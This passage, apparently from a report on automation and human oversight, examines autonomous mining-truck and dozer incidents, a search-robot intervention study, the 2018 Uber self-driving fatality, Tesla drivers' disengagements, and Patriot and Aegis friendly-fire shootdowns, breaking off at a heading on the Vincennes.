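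Controllers can make mistakes when they operate trucks remotely. When automatic tipping failed at Jimblebar, a controller had to check a signal light and then tip the truck's load remotely, but trucks sometimes tipped while the light was red. At another site, a software error let a controller bypass an interlock and empty a truck at a closed crusher.

The Western Australian regulator's public database contains summaries of 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a human driver entered a truck's path and made it brake, and seven of those ended in a collision. Many of the drivers had misread or missed the information on their screens. In one near miss, however, a driver went straight through a junction less than 10 metres from a braking truck and did not report it. Both reviews suggest that the driver may have relied on the truck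 to stop. Using a protective stop to gain right of way would be misuse of the automation. On a wet road, the truck might have slid into the vehicle.

Manual driving is dangerous too, so these incidents don't show that driverless trucks are more dangerous. At Jimblebar, haul-truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over four years that spanned their introduction. Rio Tinto reports 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones. These figures come from the companies, and Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are mostly in Australia, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the gap, but only a large bias could account for a tenfold difference.

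### The collision at Wilpinjong

On 27 May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer that nobody had overridden reversed into an excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The remote operator, a trainee under instruction, was supervising three dozers and had just switched to another to find out why it had stopped pushing.

The method required an excavator to clear loose material from the back of the dozers' work area. A rule prohibited machines with drivers from working in active slots, but no collision-avoidance system was operating. At about 1.30 pm the operator resumed work behind a bank of earth that separated the excavator from the dozers. Ten minutes later the excavator passed the end of the bank and entered the slot of a dozer that was reversing to begin its next push.

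The dozer pushed the excavator about a metre and a half sideways into the base of the rock face. It then kept driving toward its programmed position, hitting the excavator several times, until it lost traction and its control system registered a fault. The sequence lasted about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

Cameras showed the danger to the remote operator before the impact, but the workstation used most of its display space for the four cameras on the selected dozer. It showed each of the other dozers in only two small pictures in a side panel. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it entirely understandable that someone looking for a fault on one machine did not see what another was about to do. In the invented example above, the machine lost 3 seconds of working time when the operator looked away for a minute. At Wilpinjong, the unwatched dozer had no working means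 of detecting the excavator, so it did not stop and wait for help.

### What is known about production pressure in mines

None of the incident accounts in the two reviews names production pressure as a cause. The regulators cited confusing modes, missing warnings, poor communication between people and systems, and people not following rules. But many of the public summaries are only a few sentences long, so they would probably not mention a quota even if there had been one.

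The accounts do not show that anyone was in a hurry, that a manager had asked for more output, or that anyone had considered stopping the dozers at Wilpinjong and decided against it. Time may still have mattered in some of these cases. The job of the workers who boarded the trucks in 2019 was to get two idle machines moved. At Wilpinjong, stopping the dozers while the excavator cleared up behind them would have removed the danger but also halted the pushing.

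There is better evidence that control rooms are short of staff. A controller told a researcher that one person looked after about 25 trucks on average and that the work was "relentless". Another researcher saw controllers work up to six hours without a break, sometimes because nobody could replace them, and stay past the end of 12-hour shifts. They also had to manually report information that the fleet software already recorded. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a vicious circle in which the shortage raises workloads, people burn out and the shortage gets worse.

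Under these conditions, someone might restart a truck without checking it. But the conditions come from studies of other control rooms, and no published account links them to a particular override. To establish a link, an investigator would need to know how many machines had stopped at the time, how long each had waited and what the controller would have had to explain at the end of the shift.

### Sixteen search missions

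Search robots allow a more direct comparison between intervening and leaving the machines alone. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots searched tunnels, underground buildings and caves for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins representing survivors. A team led by the Australian science agency CSIRO tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break. Robinson and colleagues used that team's system in 16 missions adapted from the contest.

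The first four runs took place in caves and lasted an hour each, and the researchers analysed them from the logs. Operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours, mainly to send them to new areas, and this manual driving led to two extra finds. Because the robots needed so little help, the researchers designed a controlled test of whether they needed any.

They ran 12 half-hour missions over three days on an outdoor course with ramps, rocks, narrow gaps and dead ends, and changed the layout each day. Two expert operators each ran one pair of missions on each layout, usually with two tracked robots and one four-legged robot. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could intervene at any time. In the second, the robots searched the same course alone, and the operator could only confirm or reject the objects they reported. Each mission had 16 hidden objects.

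| Missions | Found when the operator could intervene | Found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the robots' total as 81, which seems to include two objects the operator confirmed after time had run out in mission 8. With or without those objects, most of the gap comes from missions 5 and 6. If those two missions are excluded, the totals are 76 and 72. An added obstacle had left a narrow opening, and in mission 6 a robot got through it but then did not generate a task to continue. The operator thought driving it a little further or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough.

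On the same layout in mission 8, the robots alone found 14 objects, as many as either operator did. The operators therefore seem to have been most useful for guarding against an occasional bad run. The study had six pairs of missions and two operators, too few to show how often such runs would occur.

Operators rarely used the joystick even when they were free to, driving by hand for about two minutes per mission on average. For 70% of the mission time they used "directed autonomy", in which the operator assigns a task or marks an area as a priority and the robots find their own way. This takes much less attention than a full takeover, because the operator can direct one robot and go back to watching the others.

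Intervening also brought some benefits that the final score does not show. With an operator's help, the robots made their first detection after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for the robots alone, and covered about 11% more ground. In missions 1 and 2, both teams found 15 objects, but the robots with an operator detected the last one nearly nine minutes sooner. In missions 11 and 12, where both teams found all 16, the robots alone finished nearly four minutes sooner.

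### Objects that waited for the operator

While operators were directing robots, they were slower to deal with what the robots had found. On average, a detection waited 1 minute 43 seconds for review when the operator could intervene and 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots worked alone. Operators then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report an object when they could intervene, compared with 31 seconds when the robots worked alone.

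Some individual delays were much longer. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds, but the operator did not review the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission and scored the find at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In mission 2, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the same mannequin, yet the operator had scored it by 7 minutes 44 seconds, about six minutes earlier than in mission 1.

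The comparison is a little unfair to the operators. The scoring gave them little reason to report quickly, as long as they reported before the end. They had also already seen each course when they watched the robots search it alone, so they may have recognised the objects faster that time. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because the robots could detect objects in several places at once, while one person had to both guide them and check their pictures.

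### Wanting to take over

Operators often took over to save time. One explained that the robots needed time to plan and limited their speed according to their distance from their path, and that a person with a joystick could avoid both delays. In mission 7, the operator switched to driving by hand when one robot had fallen over, another was making slow progress and time was running out. Asked why, he mentioned "panic" and knowing that there were still objects to find. He found 14 in that mission, the same number as the robots found without him in mission 8.

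This took up the operator's attention. A robot detected a drill and a rope about 12 minutes into mission 7, but he did not score either until about 27 minutes in. He could easily have lost both if another robot had got into trouble at the end.

The other operator had struggled with technical problems before mission 5 and said he then wanted to intervene more often, though he was unsure whether his mood or the harder course was the reason. During that mission he took the controller because a robot was not reaching its waypoint quickly enough, but he still did not finish searching that section.

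Some takeovers damage the robots. The operators recalled an earlier cave run in which they lost confidence in the autonomous driving and took over, causing robots to roll over and break. In mission 2, by contrast, the operator watched a four-legged robot walk into grass, where he would normally have pulled it out, and the robot fell. He said that intervening might have prevented the fall, but he was not sure.

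The operators found watching without a joystick less stressful, and rated the missions in which they could intervene as significantly more demanding. But watching was also frustrating, and one operator said he had "wanted to jump in" to help the robots. After several of these runs, both operators said they trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. One concluded that he should leave the robots alone unless he had a clear reason to intervene, and thought new operators should start by watching an autonomous run.

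This is a promising way to improve trust calibration, because an operator who always steps in never learns what would have happened otherwise. The operators came to trust the robots more, and also became more specific about where the robots needed help, such as in narrow gaps and large open areas that the robots kept trying to explore. But the evidence comes from interviews with two experts who had each worked on about 100 runs, and the researchers did not test whether either of them intervened less afterwards.

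A mine would need some of the study's precautions to copy the exercise. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, and one operator said he barely thought about safety because he knew the observers were there. At Wilpinjong, one trainee and an instructor were responsible for three dozers with no working collision avoidance. The search operators wanted the system to alert them when a robot was in trouble. In mission 11, a motor fault stopped a robot, and the operator had no way of knowing until he checked on it.

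## Uber's suppressed braking and drivers who switch automation off

The operator of a self-driving test car sits inside it and has only that car to watch, but may have just a few seconds to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator was in the driver's seat. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to suppress emergency braking for one second because they worried about false alarms.

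The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators had the car's data and video of the operator, so they could reconstruct what the car and the operator were doing almost to the tenth of a second.

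### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), then predicted its path from the usual behaviour of that class and the object's previous positions.

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary. The engineers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg was, although the operators' training covered this.

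| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane | |
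| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the system began a gradual slowdown |
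| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turned the steering wheel |

The system tracked Herzberg throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it erased the evidence that she was moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. The car slowed slightly in the last second and a half, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

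### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking beyond set limits. These were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (0.71 g), and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 metres per second cubed. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so Uber's limit left part of the car's braking power unused.

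In an emergency, Uber's system did not brake for the first second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator that the delay had started. If the hazard was still there after the second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

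The second check could rarely lead to hard braking when the hazard was real. In an invented example, a car is doing 44 mph and a stationary object is 26 metres ahead. Stopping in time takes a deceleration of about 7.5 metres per second squared, which is just over the limit, so the system waits. A second later the object is about 6 metres away, and stopping would take around 30 metres per second squared, far more than a car's brakes can produce. The system would then slow the car gently, and the car would hit the object. The rule worked well only if the hazard was false or moved out of the way, or if the operator stepped in.

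The limit on jerk also mattered in Tempe. At 5 metres per second cubed, a car needs 1.4 seconds to build up to Uber's maximum deceleration, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within the limits on jerk and deceleration would have cut the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. If the jerk limit had been 20, the value Uber later adopted, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive. If the car had used all the grip the road offered, with no lag in the brakes, it could have stopped just before reaching her.

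Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This desensitised the automation in every car in the fleet. As in the earlier worked example, false alarms would probably have far outnumbered real emergencies.

### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. In this report's terms, Uber had disabled one safeguard and desensitised another.

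Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In some variations, slowing down was enough to give her time to walk clear.

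The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The Volvo system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg or at least made the impact much less severe.

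Accounts of why Uber switched off automatic braking have changed. The NTSB's 2018 *Preliminary Report* said that later findings would supplement or correct it, and several did. The table compares the final report with the preliminary findings as the Los Angeles Times and Fortune (2018) reported them.

| | Preliminary findings, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
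| Speed at detection | 43 mph | 44.3 mph |
| Classifications | Unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle | Vehicle first, then repeated changes |
| Need for emergency braking recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Alert to the operator | The system was not designed to give one | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Reason for switching off the Volvo's braking | To reduce erratic behaviour | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands |
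| Operator's phone | She said she was not using it | It was streaming a television show |

In 2018, Uber appeared to have disabled the Volvo's automatic braking to make the car behave less erratically. According to the final report, it was off because the Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The report attributes the delay in Uber's own system to worries about false alarms. The two explanations for disabling the Volvo's braking are compatible, since a car that receives conflicting brake commands might well behave erratically. But the false-alarm explanation is well documented only for Uber's own system.

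### The operator as the last safeguard

After Uber suppressed its own system's braking and switched off Volvo's, it relied on the operator to prevent a collision. She was looking down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before. During the 31.5 minutes the car had been moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

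Investigators who visited the crash site at night found that the streetlights would have let an attentive operator see Herzberg. They calculated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond. An operator who waited for the car to signal a problem would have had only 0.2 seconds. Uber's design could work only if operators watched the road as closely as if they were driving.

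Even an attentive operator might have lost some of that time. Someone who sees a pedestrian ahead of a self-driving car has to decide whether the car has detected her too and is about to slow down. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. This gave them a reason to wait, and the car gave no sign during the suppressed second that the operator needed to intervene.

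Long, uneventful shifts made it harder to keep watching. The NTSB notes that people become worse at spotting a system's failures as those failures become rarer. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Suppressing the response to false alarms may have added to the problem. It made the ride smoother without making the system better at recognising what was on the road, so an operator would have felt fewer sudden stops as reminders that the system still made mistakes.

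### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and fitted a tablet that made recording simpler. It told investigators that the change let it increase the number of test vehicles.

Uber's switch from two operators per car to one is the clearest sign of productivity pressure in the NTSB report. The switch could double the number of test miles without any new staff. But the person watching the road now sometimes had to look at a tablet, and nobody was in the passenger seat to spot a hazard or object if the operator watched a television show. The crash happened about five months after the switch.

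Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, which could have replaced some of that supervision. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Under Uber's rules, using a phone while operating a car meant dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

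Unlike the supervisors at Ajin's car-parts plant, who watched workers skip lockout, Uber's supervisors may not have known what this operator was doing. They had a way to find out but seldom used it. The company's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for deciding whether they were safe enough.

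### The allegation about a smooth ride

In press accounts from 2018, insiders alleged that Uber's self-driving team was under pressure to give the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth demonstration ride. If so, every sudden stop would have embarrassed the team, and engineers would have had a strong reason to make the car brake less readily.

The NTSB's findings don't mention such a ride, so the claim rests on what insiders told reporters. It is plausible, but engineers would have had reason to suppress false braking even if no executive had planned to ride. Uber stopped carrying members of the public in its test cars in November 2017, so their comfort can't explain why the setting was still in place in March 2018.

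### Could Uber have left full braking on?

A car that often brakes hard for no reason can cause accidents, because the driver behind may not stop in time. On this view, full emergency braking with so many false alarms might have injured more people than it protected. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed false braking.

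The NTSB partly accepts the argument, saying that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect errors. It objects that Uber combined the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, and did not fully replace the Volvo safeguards it had switched off.

The objection is convincing because Uber had other ways to deal with false alarms. It could have kept the second operator, tested at lower speeds, or sounded an alert when suppression began, which would have given the operator one more second. If the system braked falsely so often that enabling its brakes was unsafe, that was a good reason not to test it at 45 mph at night with one person on board.

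### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. When testing resumed, Uber left the Volvo's warning and emergency braking on. Engineers had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's own radars, and had worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. Once Uber had reason to remove the obstacles that had justified switching off the Volvo system, it did so within nine months.

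Uber also phased out action suppression. The new system brakes in an emergency even if braking can only soften the impact. It keeps an object's previous positions when it reclassifies the object, and allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

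Uber reported no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. This doesn't prove that the old car could have done without suppression, because the new car had better software and drove much more slowly. A car can stop from 25 mph in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it has more time to check a hazard before it must brake hard.

Uber put a second operator back in each car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It moved operator training into a new, separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

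The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

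Action suppression is not in that statement, although a separate finding was that the braking design increased the risk. Putting the operator first is reasonable, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But Rasmussen's warning about accident investigations also applies. Uber had designed a system that needed constant attention from a person working alone, and had rarely checked whether the operator was paying attention, so a different distracted operator could have had the same accident.

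### Tesla drivers who take over

Private drivers have no employer or quota, but they also override cars that seem too slow or cautious. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users about when and why they disengaged it. All had Autopilot, which steers and controls speed mainly on motorways, and 82% also had an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD Beta), which extended this to other roads. Drivers had to supervise both.

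The interviewees were mostly men recruited through online forums, and many were enthusiasts who liked testing each software release. The study lists every reason that came up at least five times but does not report how common each was. It can show why people take over, but it cannot show how often they do or whether they are safer when they do.

Some drivers took over to save time. One said the car was "more careful and cautious" than they would be, so they drove themselves when in a hurry. Another switched FSD Beta off when running late because it obeyed all the traffic laws. Several complained that it crept forward at junctions when nothing was coming. They often pressed the accelerator to speed it up, which overrides the system's speed control but leaves the rest of the system on.

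A change made to comply with traffic law had a similar effect. FSD Beta used to roll through stop signs, as many American drivers do, until the federal road safety regulator intervened and Tesla made it stop completely. One driver said they used FSD Beta less because the car now stopped for so long at stop signs. If that driver also rolls through stop signs when driving by hand, the change has no effect on those trips.

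Drivers also felt pressure from other people on the road. They took over when someone was following closely or when they expected to be honked at. One was embarrassed at the thought of a woman with a dog seeing the car make a terrible turn. These drivers were responding to the car delaying other people, because a hesitant car at a junction can hold up a whole line of traffic and the person in the driver's seat gets the blame.

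False braking led to longer overrides. One driver's car slowed from 80 to 40 mph on a clear motorway, and the car behind nearly hit it. The driver didn't use the system for about a month. Another driver began using it only when nobody else was around. These accounts support Uber's concern about false braking. But private drivers have an advantage over Uber's engineers, because they can switch the whole system off and drive an ordinary car. Uber wanted to keep testing, so it left the car driving itself and weakened the braking.

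Drivers often took over for safety rather than out of impatience. They described cars that steered towards other traffic, started to run red lights or accelerated towards a moving train. Taking over was plainly right in those cases, but early takeovers are harder to judge. One driver said the car braked so late that they had to choose between waiting and braking themselves. They were fairly sure it would stop, but braked about 80% of the time anyway. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody can know what the car would have done.

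Some drivers also switched FSD Beta off when they were tired, because they found supervising it more demanding than driving. Uber's operators could take manual control at any moment, but their job was to keep the system driving and watch it for a whole shift. An operator who switched it off because supervising was too tiring would have stopped doing the work Uber was paying for. In February 2018, a month before the crash, Uber sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators could go home without being punished. It had told them nothing else about fatigue.

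## Patriot and Aegis crews with seconds to decide

Unlike the operator in Uber's test car, who had to make up for a machine that braked too late, air-defence crews supervise a machine that may be ready to fire before they have identified its target. Stopping it takes time they may not have, and if the target is an incoming missile, a delay could kill them. Time pressure therefore gives them a reason to let the machine go ahead, whereas in a factory it gives people a reason to override it.

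The US Army's Patriot system uses radars and missile launchers on the ground, and the Navy's Aegis system does a similar job on ships. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, each time after the system falsely reported a missile. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

### From detection to launch

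A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where the crew sits. The radar follows each object it detects and produces a record of its movement, called a track. The computer then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile (which flies in an arc and falls on its target) or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself).

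The classification depends partly on the object's flight path and partly on identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. A missing reply makes a hostile classification more likely, although the transponder may have failed.

Patriot and Aegis both let the crew choose how much to automate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the modes. In Aegis, the crew can switch on sets of rules called "doctrines".

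| What the machine does | What the crew does | Patriot mode | Aegis mode | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Identifies each one and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification | No shot |
| Labels tracks, for example as friendly or hostile | Decides whether to fire | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | No shot |
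| Picks out the threatening targets | Approves each shot | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | No shot |
| Fires at targets that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | The system fires |

If a crew can't decide, the system holds fire in the third mode and fires in the fourth. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

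### How automatic fire became the Army's default

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of Patriot's history. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the system in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the rules for automatic fire came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would have mattered much less than a missed warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and more ways to misidentify them.

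Early studies found that Patriot's rules worked poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first deployed the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war, although the physicist Theodore Postol and other critics disputed how many Scuds it had hit. Hawley heard anecdotal reports that crews had nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

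After that war, the Army cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default.

Hawley took part in this dispute, and his account presents him as right throughout. But the official inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns support his main point, that the Army had taught crews to trust the system too readily.

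### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just started its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what the Patriot crew saw. They were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

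Several earlier failures had made the mistake more likely. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq had, so a descending Tornado could fit it. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes could have helped only if the Tornado's transponder still worked in that mode.

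The battery also could not see the wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. In the meantime, it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that it was firing automatically.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

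The crews' choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile would kill 20 people at the battery and that an aircraft mistaken for one carries two. If the crew must fire now or never, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the object is a missile exceeds 1 in 11. A crew could therefore think an alarm was probably false and still have good reason to shoot. But a crew with a minute to decide can keep watching. Another 20 seconds might show the object turning, though the crew might lose the chance of a second shot. Training crews to engage early discourages them from using that time.

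The British summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes a crew who decided to fire and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. If the battery was in that mode, its human check added little. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

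US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. This seems fair to the crew, but the British inquiry listed those rules among the causes.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready again.

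On 2 April, radio interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that wasn't there. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher engaged the false track.

This type of missile switches on its own seeker near the target, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) says that two Patriots hit the aircraft and names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. He died instantly. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

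Standby was a reasonable idea, but it made an ordinary order to ready the launchers dangerous because that order could also authorize a shot. It also delayed any launch after the decision to fire, which gave a director a reason to ready the launchers early. Semi-automatic mode would have required separate approval to fire, though Hawley says ballistic missiles leave too little time for that much human involvement.

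An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. To abort it, the director would have had to realise during the missile's flight that his order had caused a launch and that the track was false.

In the third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, says the aircraft's crew believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter. Tracking a friendly aircraft as a target can therefore endanger a Patriot battery even if its crew holds fire, because the pilot may also have only moments to respond.

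### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and the missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces. Any criticism of automatic fire has to account for this record, because slower crews might have missed some of the missiles.

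But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, with some 60 Patriot units monitoring the airspace. The board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile, was likely to happen eventually.

Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, so a crew that believed every alarm would have been right nine times. In the earlier factory example, only about 1% of stops were real, so the operator learned to distrust them. Patriot crews had much better reason to believe an alarm, which made the false ones harder to catch. But the 11 cases include only alarms that led to a shot, so the share of all alarms that were real may have been lower.

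The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radars did not share information well enough to give crews a common picture. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The first two shortfalls left crews with little independent evidence to check the system's classification.

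### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army and the Navy to show how an organisation can encourage automation bias. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic functions, but the services used them differently. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and critics said Army training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warns that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and states that the crew are responsible for the result.

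The comparison shows that automation bias has institutional as well as personal causes. A Patriot operator who trusted the system was following doctrine, training and the example of 1991. Telling that operator to be more sceptical would have done little while the Army taught the opposite.

But the same Navy manual says that if time is short and the right IFF reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Navy crews might doubt the equipment more than Army crews did and still fire at an aircraft with a broken transponder, because distrust of a machine does not make people cautious about shooting if the rule for uncertain cases is to shoot.

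### The Vincennes

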